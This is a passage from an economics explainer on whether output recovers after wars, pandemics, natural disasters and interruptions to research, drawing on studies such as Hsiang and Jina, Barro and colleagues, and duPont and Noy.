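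Lasting peace may also be partly a result of recovery. People with jobs have less reason to join a rebellion, and a government with more revenue can provide better services and security. Many countries that have five years of peace would therefore probably have grown well anyway, so the difference between the two groups probably overstates the effect of peace.

Balima and colleagues find little sign of the investment surge that Solow's growth model predicts after a war. Employment recovers as soldiers take civilian jobs and refugees return, but capital and productivity grow no faster than in countries that had no war. Growth that comes from rising employment must slow once those people are back at work.

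Lack of credit is one likely reason output stays low after a war, as it is after banking crises. War destroys property that firms could have used as security for loans. Benmelech and Monteiro find that lending falls by 8% at the start of a conflict and is 24% lower after ten years, while interest rates hardly change. If firms had wanted to borrow less, interest rates should have fallen, so banks were probably refusing to lend.

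Balima and colleagues' follow-up paper supports this explanation with data on about five million firms in 53 countries. Among firms within 20 kilometres of earlier fighting, the survivors on average hired a few more workers but did not rebuild their capital, and firms short of finance had the most persistent shortfalls. But credit can't explain all of the lost output. In Benmelech and Monteiro's sample, investment fell by only 3% in the richer half of countries and by 19% in the poorer half, yet output fell by about as much in both.

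### Why Germany and Japan did better

Losing a war usually makes the economic damage worse. Benmelech and Monteiro find that output in defeated countries is 21% lower after a decade, while the winners have no statistically clear loss. Olson may have been right that defeat helped Germany and Japan, but they would be exceptions. The phoenix factor was a claim about major powers in very large wars. Those countries had industry, experienced managers and effective governments before the fighting began, so their record is a poor guide to how poor countries recover from civil war.

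The clearest difference in the figures is in productivity, which grew rapidly in West Germany and Japan in the 1950s but after most wars grows no faster than in countries at peace. Both countries also had plenty of skilled workers. War kills people and often leaves survivors less able to work. In survey data from 41 countries, Balima and colleagues found that older people who had lived through more years of conflict had worse physical and mental health and scored lower on tests of memory and basic numeracy.

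Neither country went back to war, and both built institutions that encouraged investment. Germany is an unusually good test of how much institutions matter because its two halves had been through the same war. As Benmelech and Monteiro report, Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm found that bombed cities recovered quickly in West Germany but not in East Germany. The two halves also differed in other ways, including their access to foreign trade, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause, but it shows that destruction alone doesn't determine how well a place recovers. Federle and colleagues find that after a typical war, courts become less independent and elections less fair, and that these changes persist.

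Foreign aid is a less convincing explanation, since Japan received none from the Marshall Plan. The IMF chapter describes six rapid recoveries, including those of Bosnia and Herzegovina after 1995 and Rwanda after 2001. Both received aid worth about 20% of GDP a year for five years, and Bosnia's output grew by an average of 24.5% a year. But these cases were selected for their rapid recovery, so they can't show how often large amounts of aid fail to produce one. Across a wider set of regions, aid was associated with faster local growth mainly where governance was good.

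The comparison also depends on how long researchers follow each country. In 1950, eleven years after the war in Europe began, German income per head was still 41% below its pre-1914 path. A study that stopped after ten years would have found huge losses and little recovery in Germany. Some of the countries in the recent studies could also catch up in their second decade, especially if they stay at peace. But Germany's later growth depended on rapid gains in investment and productivity, and after most wars neither has appeared in the first five years of peace.

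## Did economies recover from COVID-19 and earlier pandemics?

American output returned to the path forecast before the COVID-19 pandemic, then rose above it. Output in the euro area, Britain and China is still below the path forecast in January 2020, though later shocks explain part of the shortfall. Earlier pandemics are hard to compare with COVID-19, because the worst of them killed enough workers to change the value of labour and capital.

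### When workers die and capital survives

A war kills people and destroys buildings and machines, while a pandemic leaves the capital stock intact. In Solow's growth model, losing workers and losing capital have opposite effects on wages and on the return on capital. The table shows the immediate effects, assuming that capital receives one-third of income and that the return on capital was 10% before the shock.

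| | Country loses 10% of its workers | Country loses 10% of its capital |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | −6.8% | −3.5% |
| Output per worker, and wages | +3.6% | −3.5% |
| Return on capital | Falls to 9.3% | Rises to 10.7% |

A country that has lost capital gradually rebuilds it. But when workers are scarce, each already has more equipment than usual, so there is less reason to invest. Output per worker then drifts back down to its old path, and total output falls further, until it is 10% below its path. Total output recovers only if the population recovers.

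*Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics?* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2020) examines the aftermath of 19 pandemics since the fourteenth century that each killed at least 100,000 people. Output figures rarely go back that far, so the paper relies mainly on European interest rates, which are available from 1314. It uses them to estimate the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted return on safe assets at which saving matches investment and prices stay stable. Twenty years after a pandemic, the natural rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been.

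They then compared pandemics with wars, using data from 1495 onwards.

| | 20 years after a pandemic | 20 years after a war | 40 years after a pandemic | 40 years after a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rate of interest, Europe | −1.3 points | +0.6 points | −0.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Real wages, Britain | +7% | 0% | +8% | +6% |
| GDP per head, England | +5% | −1% | +8% | +1% |

The results after 20 years fit the model well, and they don't depend on the Black Death, which came before this period. After 40 years, no difference between pandemics and wars is statistically clear. The wage and output figures also come from a single country. Jordà and his co-authors had to count every pandemic equally, whether it struck one city or the whole world, because estimates of some death tolls vary by a factor of five or ten.

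*GDP effects of pandemics* finds that GDP per head rose in Britain after plague because the population shrank by more than GDP did, leaving the survivors with more land each. The rise therefore does not mean that output recovered. The extra land may also explain why the effects lasted for decades. Unlike surplus machines, land does not wear out, so workers in a farming economy could stay better off until the population grew back.

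### The influenza of 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 40 million people, or 2.1% of the world's population, according to *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020). Deaths on that scale make labour only slightly scarcer. In the model above, losing 2% of workers raises output per worker by only 0.7%, so the disruption caused by illness could easily outweigh that gain.

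Barro and his co-authors measured the economic damage by comparing growth in 42 countries between 1901 and 1929. They could separate the effects of influenza from those of the First World War because many countries had the disease but stayed out of the fighting. For every 1% of the population that died of influenza, GDP per head fell by about 3%. They conclude that the pandemic lowered GDP by 6% and consumption by 8% in the typical country. But these figures use the worldwide death rate, which India's enormous death toll pulled up. At the average country's death rate of 1.4%, the fall in GDP is about 4%.

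Whether the loss lasted is much less certain. The point estimates imply that GDP per head recovered fully within about four years, while consumption made up only a little over half of its loss within eight. The margins of error are so wide that Barro and colleagues can't rule out either a full recovery in GDP or none. The same method gives a clearer result for the war, after which roughly half of the loss in GDP per head was permanent.

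Regional data from Italy, where about 1.2% of the population died, suggest that the disruption was short. Carillo and Jappelli find that growth in GDP per head was about 6.5% lower in the regions with the highest mortality than in those with the lowest, and that this difference in growth disappeared within three years. The worst-hit regions may still not have made up the lost ground, because growth rates can be equal even if the level of GDP per head remains lower.

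The United States had a death rate of only 0.5%, which would lower GDP by 1.5% on Barro and colleagues' estimates. Using weekly and monthly data, Velde (2022) found in *What Happened to the U.S. Economy during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?* that the epidemic reduced the labour supply sharply but briefly, and that the recession was short and mostly due to the end of the war. According to an earlier version of the paper (2020), industrial output rebounded within months, and there was no sign of more business failures or financial stress.

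Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner reported in 2020 that American cities with stricter closures of schools, theatres and other public places during the 1918 flu pandemic did no worse economically afterwards than other cities, and perhaps did better. Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi (2020), in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, objected that the stricter cities had already been growing faster before the pandemic. After adjusting for this, they estimated an effect close to zero, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

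In *Response to Lilley, Lilley, and Rinaldi (2020)*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2020) showed that part of the criticism rested on poor data. The Census Bureau had estimated cities' 1917 populations by extending their 1900–1910 growth in a straight line, which put Seattle's 1917 population above its 1930 census count. But they conceded that the stricter cities had grown faster between 1899 and 1909, and called their own evidence "indicative, not conclusive".

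The final version, *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (2022), makes a more modest claim. It finds that fast and strict measures halved peak mortality, and that economic disruption was similar in strict and lenient cities. Because the dispute was about the effect of the measures, it doesn't settle how much damage the disease itself did. The study is also only a rough guide to 2020, when governments closed far more of the economy for much longer.

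### How far output recovered after COVID-19

COVID-19 reduced output by much more than its deaths alone would have. About 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of the world's population, and most of them were past working age. Output fell mainly because governments closed businesses and people stayed at home.

Output quickly regained its pre-pandemic level in the largest economies. China's recovered in the second quarter of 2020, after a single quarter of steep decline. American output passed its late-2019 level in the first quarter of 2021, five quarters after the peak, and the euro area followed in the second half of that year. Britain took eight quarters. Official figures originally put British output at the end of 2021 at 1.2% below its pre-pandemic level, but in 2023 statisticians revised this to 0.6% above.

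Regaining the expected path is a harder test, and the best benchmark is a forecast from before the shock. In January 2020 the IMF published growth forecasts for that year and the next. The table extends its 2021 rates (1.7% a year for the United States, 1.4% for the euro area, 1.5% for Britain and 5.8% for China) to 2026. Actual output comes from official growth figures, except in the last column, which uses the IMF's October 2026 forecasts as reported in SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026) and Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The differences are approximate.

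| Output compared with the January 2020 path | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0% | +1% | +3% | +4% |
| Euro area | −3% | −1% | −2% | −2% |
| Britain | −5% | −2% | −4% | −4% |
| China | −1% | −3% | −5% | −6% |

The United States was back on its pre-pandemic path by 2021 and has since risen further above it. The euro area and Britain were catching up until 2022 and then fell back, which we would not expect if the pandemic had only caused a fixed loss of output. The obvious cause is the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which hurt Europe much more than the United States, a large gas producer. The euro area's recovery by 2022 may look slightly too strong because multinational companies' accounts inflate Irish GDP. Britain's output also reflects the effects of leaving the European Union's single market in 2021.

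China's gap has kept widening. Its 2022 lockdowns contributed, but so did the collapse of a property boom that began long before the pandemic. The IMF had also expected Chinese growth to slow after 2021, so about one percentage point of the gap in 2026 arises only because the table extends the 2021 rate.

Poor countries did worse. In October 2023 the IMF estimated that output in low-income countries was on average more than 6.5% below pre-pandemic projections. In January 2024 the World Bank expected people in about 40% of these countries to still be poorer at the end of the year than in 2019. Their total output had hardly fallen in 2020, but their populations were growing quickly, so output per head fell.

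Worldwide averages hide these differences. NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* reproduces a World Bank assessment that the recovery was, on one measure, the strongest in six decades, because world GDP per head was 10% higher in 2025 than just before the pandemic. This compares GDP per head with its pre-pandemic level rather than its pre-pandemic trend. Growth of 10% in six years is only 1.6% a year, so if GDP per head would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it was still 2.3% below trend in 2025.

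Comparisons with the January 2020 forecasts become less informative every year because new shocks keep changing output. In 2026, war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. According to Global Times, the IMF estimates that the closure will reduce world growth by about 0.3 percentage points this year, after allowing for higher production elsewhere and the use of stored oil. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that the AI boom is offsetting damage from higher energy prices, but that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and related equipment.

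AI investment therefore probably explains some of America's lead in 2026, but it can't explain why American output was back on its path in 2021, before the boom began. The figures for 2021 and 2022 are more useful than the latest ones for judging recovery from the pandemic, though some of the pandemic's effects may take longer to appear.

### Why was 2020 so different from 2008?

The American recession of 2020 was deeper than the one that followed the financial crisis, but the recovery was several times faster.

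| United States | 2007–2009 recession | 2020 recession |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output from its peak | 4% | 9% |
| Time from the peak until output regained it | About 3 years | 5 quarters |
| Highest unemployment rate | 10% | 14.8% |
| Time from that high until unemployment regained its old low | 7½ years | 2¼ years |

Friedman's plucking model predicts this pattern. This time, output also returned to its expected path, which it had not done a decade after the financial crisis.

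One explanation is that the pandemic closed businesses without breaking the financial system. Almost four in five unemployed Americans in April 2020 were on temporary layoff, so many could return to their old jobs when their employers reopened. After 2008, most unemployed workers had to find a new employer, often in a different industry, while banks were cutting back on lending. The 1918 recession was also short and involved no financial stress, which supports this explanation.

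But banking systems avoided collapse partly because central banks bought bonds and governments guaranteed loans, which kept firms from defaulting. Avoiding a banking collapse also did not guarantee a recovery. Most low-income countries avoided one and still had some of the largest lasting losses.

Government spending was also much larger in 2020 and 2021. Congress approved about $5 trillion of pandemic relief, almost a quarter of a year's GDP, whereas the main stimulus law of 2009 was worth 5% to 6%. Households had money to spend when shops reopened, and few firms failed. This fits Romer and Romer's finding that countries recover better from financial distress when they have room to respond. Poor countries could not borrow on this scale. However, Britain also spent heavily and had a much weaker recovery, so spending can't be the whole explanation. Some of the American money raised prices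 instead of output, and inflation reached 9% in mid-2022.

European governments spent much of their support on job retention schemes, which pay part of the wages of workers whose employers have no work for them. The British scheme covered almost nine million jobs at its peak. These schemes kept unemployment low. The rate rose by less than two percentage points in both Britain and the euro area, compared with more than eleven in the United States. The schemes may have prevented the loss of skills and contacts that follows long unemployment.

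Yet American output recovered faster without a comparable scheme. Unemployment may have done less harm than usual because it was brief and benefits were generous. Some economists also think American workers moved more readily to growing firms, while European schemes kept people in jobs that were no longer needed. The aggregate figures can't settle this because the energy shock hit Europe before it had fully recovered.

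Vaccines made a lasting reopening possible. Most adults in rich countries had been vaccinated by the end of 2021, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose. Earlier vaccination may help explain why rich countries recovered more strongly, but they also had more money to spend, so the two effects are hard to separate. Vaccines can't explain the differences among rich countries, which got them at about the same time.

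Immigration helps explain why American output later rose above its path. Arrivals in 2022 and 2023 rose well above what forecasters had expected in 2020. If immigration made the workforce 2% larger than forecast, and the newcomers were as productive as other workers, about half of the 4% lead in 2026 would come from the extra workers. Output per head would then have risen much less relative to its forecast. Britain also had record immigration, with net arrivals of more than 900,000 in the year to mid-2023, yet its total output stayed below its path.

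The evidence suggests that recovery was possible in 2020 mainly because of the kind of shock it was, and that rich countries achieved it because of large public support. After 2022, American output was rising above its pre-pandemic path, so that growth had other causes, and forecasters may have been too pessimistic in January 2020.

### Warnings that failed and losses that remain

Many economists expected the pandemic to do much more lasting damage than it did. In July 2020 the CBO forecast that unemployment would stay above its pre-pandemic rate until at least 2030. Unemployment returned to that rate, 3.5%, two years later. The financial crisis had probably made forecasters pessimistic, since it was the most recent deep recession and had been followed by a decade of weak output.

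In the IMF's *History shows COVID-19's economic fallout may be with us for decades* (2020), Jordà, Singh and Taylor also forecast a sustained period of low real interest rates. They reasonably expected a smaller fall than after earlier pandemics, because COVID-19 mostly killed older people and governments were borrowing heavily, which tends to raise rates. Real rates instead rose sharply after 2021, and borrowing costs were still high in October 2026. It is too early to reject the forecast entirely, because the effect in their historical data was greatest about 20 years after a pandemic, but COVID-19 caused little of the labour shortage that would lower rates.

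The clearest remaining loss is in schooling. Reviews of test results suggest that pupils lost about a third of a school year on average, with larger losses among poorer children. In the OECD's PISA tests, the average maths score of 15-year-olds in member countries fell by about 15 points between 2018 and 2022, or roughly three-quarters of a year of learning. School closures may not explain all of that fall, because scores had already been declining in several countries, and countries that closed their schools for longer did not consistently do worse.

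An extra year of schooling typically raises earnings by about 10%, so losing a third of a year of learning would lower them by about 3%. The pandemic affected around 12 year groups of pupils, who will make up roughly a quarter of the workforce once they have all started work. If they never catch up, this rough calculation implies that output would be a little under 1% lower from the mid-2030s until they begin to retire in the 2060s. The loss would be greater if weaker skills also slowed the adoption of new technology, as the Nelson and Phelps model implies, and smaller if schools or employers made up some of the missed learning. Pupils aged 6 to 17 in 2020 are now 12 to 23, so GDP figures for 2026 include almost none of this loss.

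## Do natural disasters lower output for good?

Earthquakes, floods and storms destroy buildings and machines but rarely kill more than a tiny share of a country's people. Solow's growth model therefore predicts that output will return to its old path as the country rebuilds. The evidence is divided. A study of almost every tropical cyclone since 1950 found that national income was still below its earlier path twenty years after a storm, but a study of the deadliest disasters found lasting losses only where a revolution followed. Some cities and regions have gained from disasters, though often with outside help.

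### Four predictions

Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, sort earlier theories into four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Output at first | Output in the long run | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative destruction | Above its old path | Above its old path | Rebuilding raises demand, aid flows in and disruption encourages innovation |
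| Build back better | Below | Above | Owners replace old equipment with modern equipment |
| Recovery to trend | Below | Back on its old path | Capital is scarce and earns high returns, so money and people move in |
| No recovery | Below | Below | Repairs use money that would otherwise have paid for new investment |

Building back better is possible only if owners had been slow to modernise, because a firm that already replaces each machine at the best time gains nothing from losing one early.

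Output can stay low even if people repair everything. Suppose a family has saved $50,000 to open a workshop, and a storm destroys its house. The family spends the money on a new house and never opens the workshop. In Solow's model, capital grows faster when it is scarce, which eventually makes up for such lost investments. The no-recovery hypothesis implies that this happens too slowly to matter, or not at all.

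### A loss too gradual to notice

Many earlier studies relied on official reports of deaths and damage. These reports depend partly on how rich and well governed a country is, which also affects its growth. Hsiang and Jina avoided this problem by using weather records to reconstruct the winds of 6,712 cyclones from 1950 to 2008. They then took the highest wind speed at each point in a country and averaged these speeds over its whole area.

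They compared these figures with growth in GDP per head from 1970 to 2008, using an equation of this form:

growth this year = *β*₀ × wind this year + *β*₁ × wind last year + … + *β*₂₀ × wind 20 years ago + the country's own trend + worldwide effects of the year

Adding up the *β*s gives the total effect on income after any number of years. The equation compares a country's growth after unusually stormy years, whose timing is close to random, with the same country's growth at other times. Permanent differences between stormy and calm countries therefore don't affect the result.

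The table applies their estimates to a storm year of a severity that affected countries experience about once a decade.

| Years after the storm | Income compared with its old path | Average effect on growth in the latest five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.7% | −0.3 points a year |
| 10 | −4.3% | −0.5 points a year |
| 15 | −7.4% | −0.6 points a year |
| 20 | −7.3% | None |

This is a level loss that takes fifteen years to develop, and it puts an average country 3.7 years behind its old path. Nobody would notice it in one country's growth figures. If growth typically varies by 4 percentage points from year to year for other reasons, even a fifteen-year average is uncertain by about one point, twice the effect of the storm. Hsiang and Jina could detect the loss because they combined more than 6,000 annual observations. Construction often booms for a year or two after a storm, which may also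 hide some of the damage at first.

To test whether the pattern was a coincidence, the researchers randomly reassigned the storms to other years or countries 10,000 times and repeated the analysis. Fewer than 1% of the shuffled data sets produced a loss as large as the real one. Rich and poor countries lost similar amounts, but countries with little experience of cyclones lost more, probably because countries with more experience had invested in protection.

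The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The estimated loss after twenty years shrinks by about a third if the equation leaves out each country's own trend in growth. When Hsiang and Jina controlled for temperature and rainfall, the loss halved and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute most of that change to missing rainfall data for many small islands and to the inclusion of countries that never have cyclones. When they excluded those countries, the loss was again statistically significant and about four-fifths of the original estimate.

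The estimates also become implausible when added up over many storms. They imply that cyclones made annual growth in the Philippines 6.2 percentage points slower than in China, but the actual difference was only 5.6 points. That would leave no role for China's economic reforms. Hsiang and Jina advise caution about these simulations, and it is more likely that the losses from repeated storms don't simply add up.

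A recent retraction is another reason for caution about such estimates. In 2024 *Nature* published a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, which projected that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within about 25 years. Like Hsiang and Jina's study, it estimated how weather affects growth over several years, though it did not examine disasters. Critics, including Hsiang, found that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had greatly enlarged the projected losses, and the journal retracted the study in December 2025. Hsiang and Jina's result is less vulnerable to such an error because they found similar losses in Asia, North America and Oceania separately, and in two sets of GDP data.

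### Faster growth, or no effect?

Skidmore and Toya (2002), in *Do Natural Disasters Promote Long-Run Growth?*, found that countries with more climatic disasters, such as storms and floods, had faster growth. Their total factor productivity and their workers' skills also rose faster. Skidmore and Toya suggest that the risk of losing buildings and machines makes education a relatively better investment, and that disasters prompt firms to adopt new technology.

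The correlation between frequent disasters and faster growth is poor evidence that a country gains from being struck. It comes from comparing countries, so anything else that distinguishes disaster-prone countries could explain it. If several fast-growing economies happened to lie in the path of typhoons, storms would appear to be good for growth. The correlation also concerns the effect of living with frequent disasters, whereas Hsiang and Jina studied what happens after a particular storm. People could respond to constant risk by investing more in education and still lose income each time a storm hits.

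Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*, used synthetic control to estimate how large disasters affected output. Ten years after the deadliest 1% of disasters, each of which killed more than 233 people per million inhabitants, GDP per head was 10% lower than when the disaster struck. They estimated that it would otherwise have risen by about 18%, so the disaster left it about 24% below the level it would have reached.

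That average comes from only four countries: Nicaragua, Honduras, Iran and the Dominican Republic. Nicaragua's earthquake in 1972 and Iran's in 1978 preceded revolutions in 1979, and Iran was at war with Iraq from 1980. Nicaragua had been recovering well until its revolution. In Honduras and the Dominican Republic, which had no revolution, output did not fall measurably below the estimated path. Less deadly disasters also had no clear effect. Cavallo and colleagues (2013) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the paper.

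The political upheavals probably explain most of the 24%, but the earthquakes may have made them more likely. Nicaragua's ruler, Anastasio Somoza, diverted relief money to luxury homes for his National Guard, which lost him support among businesspeople and the middle class. In Iran, the relief effort helped Ayatollah Khomeini's followers to organise. If the earthquakes did contribute to the revolutions, they indirectly caused some of the later damage.

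The finding of no effect elsewhere is also weaker than it sounds. Two countries are too few to rule out a moderate loss after the very worst disasters. The wider group contains 18 disasters, but this method could easily miss a loss as small as the one Hsiang and Jina's estimates imply, about 4% ten years after a severe storm. The results may also differ because the disasters are ranked by deaths, and a powerful storm can do enormous damage but kill few people where warnings are good and buildings are strong.

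*The Impact of Natural Disasters on Economic Growth* describes a trade-off behind disagreements like this. Studies of many countries can estimate an average effect, but the way researchers define a disaster may bias the estimate. Case studies can use more carefully chosen comparisons, but their results may not apply elsewhere. Hsiang and Jina's wind data considerably reduce the bias from defining disasters, so their study is better evidence about storms. It is less informative about earthquakes, which strike a given place far less often.

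### Kobe after the earthquake

On 17 January 1995 an earthquake near the Japanese port of Kobe killed more than 6,400 people and destroyed property worth about $100 billion or more. Five years later the economist George Horwich concluded that the recovery had been remarkably fast, with manufacturing reaching 98% of its expected level without the earthquake within fifteen months. Journalists and economists often cited Kobe as proof that a rich region recovers quickly.

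duPont and Noy (2013), in *What happened to Kobe?*, reached the opposite conclusion by following the region for longer. They used other Japanese prefectures to estimate the path that Hyogo, the prefecture around Kobe, would have taken. This matters because Japan's whole economy was stagnating in the 1990s, so a simple extension of Kobe's earlier growth would have exaggerated the damage. In 2008 GDP per head in Hyogo was still 12% below the estimated path.

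The two findings are compatible if reconstruction supported the local economy in the early years and then ended. Kobe had restored its port's capacity by 1997, but over the next decade or so the number of cargo ships never rose above 88% of its old level. Shipping companies had found other ports, and rebuilding the docks didn't by itself give them a reason to return. Kobe's shoe industry and sake breweries also stayed much smaller than before, though duPont and Noy point out that they might have declined anyway.

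Japan's bombed cities regained their relative size after 1945, but many of their competitors had been bombed too. When an earthquake hit Kobe in 1995, its competitors were intact. duPont, Noy and colleagues (2015), in *The Long-Run Socio-Economic Consequences of a Large Disaster*, compared 1,719 Japanese cities, towns and wards and found that Kobe's population and especially its average income stayed below the levels estimated without the earthquake for more than fifteen years, while surrounding areas made some lasting gains.

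Other places therefore gained some of what Kobe lost. If the comparison prefectures also took over some of its business, the 12% figure overstates even Hyogo's own loss. The effect on Japan would have been small even if nobody elsewhere had gained. Hyogo had about 4% of the country's people, so a 12% fall in its output would lower national output by only about 0.5%.

### How Boston gained from a fire

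A fire in November 1872 destroyed 776 buildings in Boston's business district. In a 2017 paper, the economists Richard Hornbeck and Daniel Keniston used tax records to trace what happened to each plot of land. Owners put up more valuable buildings than before, and land became more valuable in the burned area and nearby. The total gain in land values roughly equaled the value of the burned buildings.

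Hornbeck and Keniston think the fire solved a coordination problem. Suppose a new warehouse costs $10,000 and raises the value of the owner's plot by $8,000 and the neighbours' plots by $4,000 in total. The district would gain $2,000, but the owner would lose $2,000, so the old warehouse stays. After a fire, every owner has to rebuild, and each can expect the neighbours to put up better buildings too. They found no similar gain in land values after fires that burned down a single building, which supports this explanation.

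Boston is good evidence that building back better can happen, but the conditions were unusual. The city was growing fast, and its old buildings no longer suited their location. Land values in the city centre may also have risen partly because it attracted businesses that would otherwise have located elsewhere. If so, the country gained less than the city centre did.

### When outsiders pay

Brigitte Roth Tran and Daniel Wilson of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that income per head in American counties was higher eight years after a disaster than it would otherwise have been. The gain came from extra jobs at first and later from higher wages. Hsiang and Jina, by contrast, found lasting losses in whole countries, even rich ones. Both findings may be right, because a county can draw on support from the rest of its country.

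Suppose a hurricane does $20 billion of damage in one of a country's 20 equally large regions, and taxpayers share the cost equally. The damaged region pays $1 billion and receives $19 billion from the others. Rebuilding creates work, raises wages and soon leaves the region with new roads and houses. Each of the other regions has $1 billion less to spend or invest, which is too little to show up clearly in its figures. A researcher who compares the damaged region with the rest will find a full recovery and perhaps a gain, although the country has paid the entire $20 billion.

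If hurricanes did the same damage in all 20 regions, each region would have to raise $20 billion itself. The regions would also compete for the same builders and materials, so rebuilding would take longer and cost more. The country might still borrow or receive aid from abroad, but after a worldwide shock there is nobody outside to help, so people can rebuild only by consuming less, working more or giving up other investments.

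Even within a rich country, outside help may not reach everyone. Insurance covered hardly any of the damage in Kobe, and duPont and Noy cited household surveys which found that, long after the earthquake, families who had trouble borrowing spent less.

### Why GDP can rise while wealth falls

A country's wealth is what it owns at a given moment, while its GDP is what it produces in a year. When an earthquake destroys a bridge, wealth falls immediately. The value of the bridge is not subtracted from GDP, but the work of rebuilding it is included. GDP falls only to the extent that people produce less without the bridge, so it can rise after a disaster if rebuilding adds more than this lost production.

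Suppose a country produces goods worth 100 a year and owns buildings and machines worth 300. An earthquake destroys property worth 15, and the country replaces 5 of that a year for three years. If the builders would otherwise have been unemployed, GDP can rise to as much as 105. After three years the country again owns 300. If it had employed those builders without an earthquake, it would own 315.

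If the builders already had jobs, rebuilding doesn't raise GDP, because they repair houses instead of building new ones. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made this argument in 1850 with the example of a broken window. The glazier earns money by replacing it, but the owner can no longer spend that money on shoes.

Net domestic product, which is GDP minus the wear and tear on buildings and machines, doesn't subtract what a catastrophe destroys, because statisticians record that loss as a separate change in the value of assets. To find out whether a country has recovered its losses, we also need to know what it owns, how much it borrowed to rebuild and what it would have built without the disaster.

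## Can the technology frontier make up lost time?

Recovery at the technology frontier differs from rebuilding a bridge after an earthquake, because engineers already know how to build the bridge, but nobody knows what discoveries a halt in research prevented. There is also much less evidence about this kind of recovery. American income per head returned close to its long-run trend after the Depression and the Second World War, but American research had continued through both. Where war or persecution did interrupt scientists' work, the losses were large and sometimes lasting. A search through several hundred graphs of technological progress found only one partial case of catch-up after an outside interruption.

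### Copying is easier than discovering

West Germany and Japan recovered quickly after 1945 partly by copying what American firms had developed in the meantime. A technology leader that stops advancing has nobody ahead of it to copy, so the German and Japanese recoveries are weak evidence about how fast a leader could make up lost time.

But few countries lead in every field. German chemists were ahead of American ones in 1914, and *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) cites a finding that American inventors patented more in the 1930s because the United States had forced the licensing of German patents after the First World War. A leading country can make up some lost time by copying others in the fields where it is behind. Catching up is hardest after a worldwide halt. It is then possible only if researchers do more than they had planned, or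 if something they need, such as equipment or the supply of trained people, kept improving during the halt.

### American income through depression and war

The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy around the start of the twentieth century, so its record is the obvious one to check for a frontier country's recovery. The table compares Maddison's figures for American income per head with an extension of the 1870–1913 trend of 1.8% growth a year.

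| Year | Income per head, 1990 dollars | Compared with trend | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 6,899 | −2% | 3.2% |
| 1933 | 4,777 | −37% | 24.9% |
| 1937 | 6,430 | −21% | 14.3% |
| 1940 | 7,010 | −19% | 14.6% |
| 1941 | 8,206 | −6% | 9.9% |
| 1944 | 12,333 | +33% | 1.2% |
| 1948 | 9,065 | −9% | 3.8% |
| 1950 | 9,561 | −7% | 5.2% |

The unemployment figures count people on government relief projects as unemployed. An alternative series that counts them as employed gives 9.2% for 1937 and 6% for 1941.

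In 1950, after the worst slump in its history and a world war, the United States was about four years behind its old path. Measured against the 1870–1929 trend instead, the shortfall was 4%. That is a small loss for two large shocks, and much smaller than the average loss seven years after a banking crisis.

The timing makes the recovery look less natural. The gap hardly changed between 1937 and 1940, then shrank from 19% to 6% in a single year, as military spending more than tripled to $6.3 billion, about 5% of national output. Military spending reached $80.5 billion in 1945. Nobody can tell how long the country would have stayed below trend without this increase. Choosing the United States also makes recovery more likely to appear in the evidence, because a leader that never recovered would probably have lost its lead.

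Falling unemployment explains much of the rise in income after 1933, but for income to return close to its rising trend, each worker also had to produce more than in 1929.

### Did technology advance during the Depression?

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that technology improved faster in the Depression years than at any other time in the twentieth century. He first made the case in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003), using growth in total factor productivity. The table shows his calculations from two older sets of estimates for the American private nonfarm economy.

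| Period | Growth a year, Solow's data | Growth a year, John Kendrick's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 1941–1948 | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Kendrick had thought that productivity growth slowed in the 1930s, because he compared 1929 with 1937. But idle factories lower measured productivity, and unemployment was far higher in 1937 than in 1929, so Field used 1941 instead, when the economy was closer to full employment. Rearmament had begun by then, but less than 3% of the military spending of 1941 to 1945 had occurred. Rearmament could have put idle factories back to work, but manufacturers had had little time to learn new methods from war production.

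Alexander Field says that the United States produced almost 40% more in 1941 than in 1929, with hardly any increase in hours worked or private capital (interview quoted in Past Speaks, *Alexander J. Field on the 1930s*, 2011). *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) gives three main reasons for the improvement. Factories finished replacing steam-age shafts and belts with small electric motors, which let them rearrange production. Governments built roads, bridges and airports that made transport and distribution cheaper. Companies also employed more researchers, with the number rising from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940.

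The third reason matters most for the question of lost time. Research usually falls after a banking crisis, but in the 1930s American companies expanded it while cutting other jobs. They founded an average of 73 laboratories a year from 1929 to 1936, compared with 66 a year from 1919 to 1928. DuPont's chemists invented nylon during the slump. Research continued through the decade in which the Depression interrupted production, so the later recovery can't show how a country makes up for missing research.

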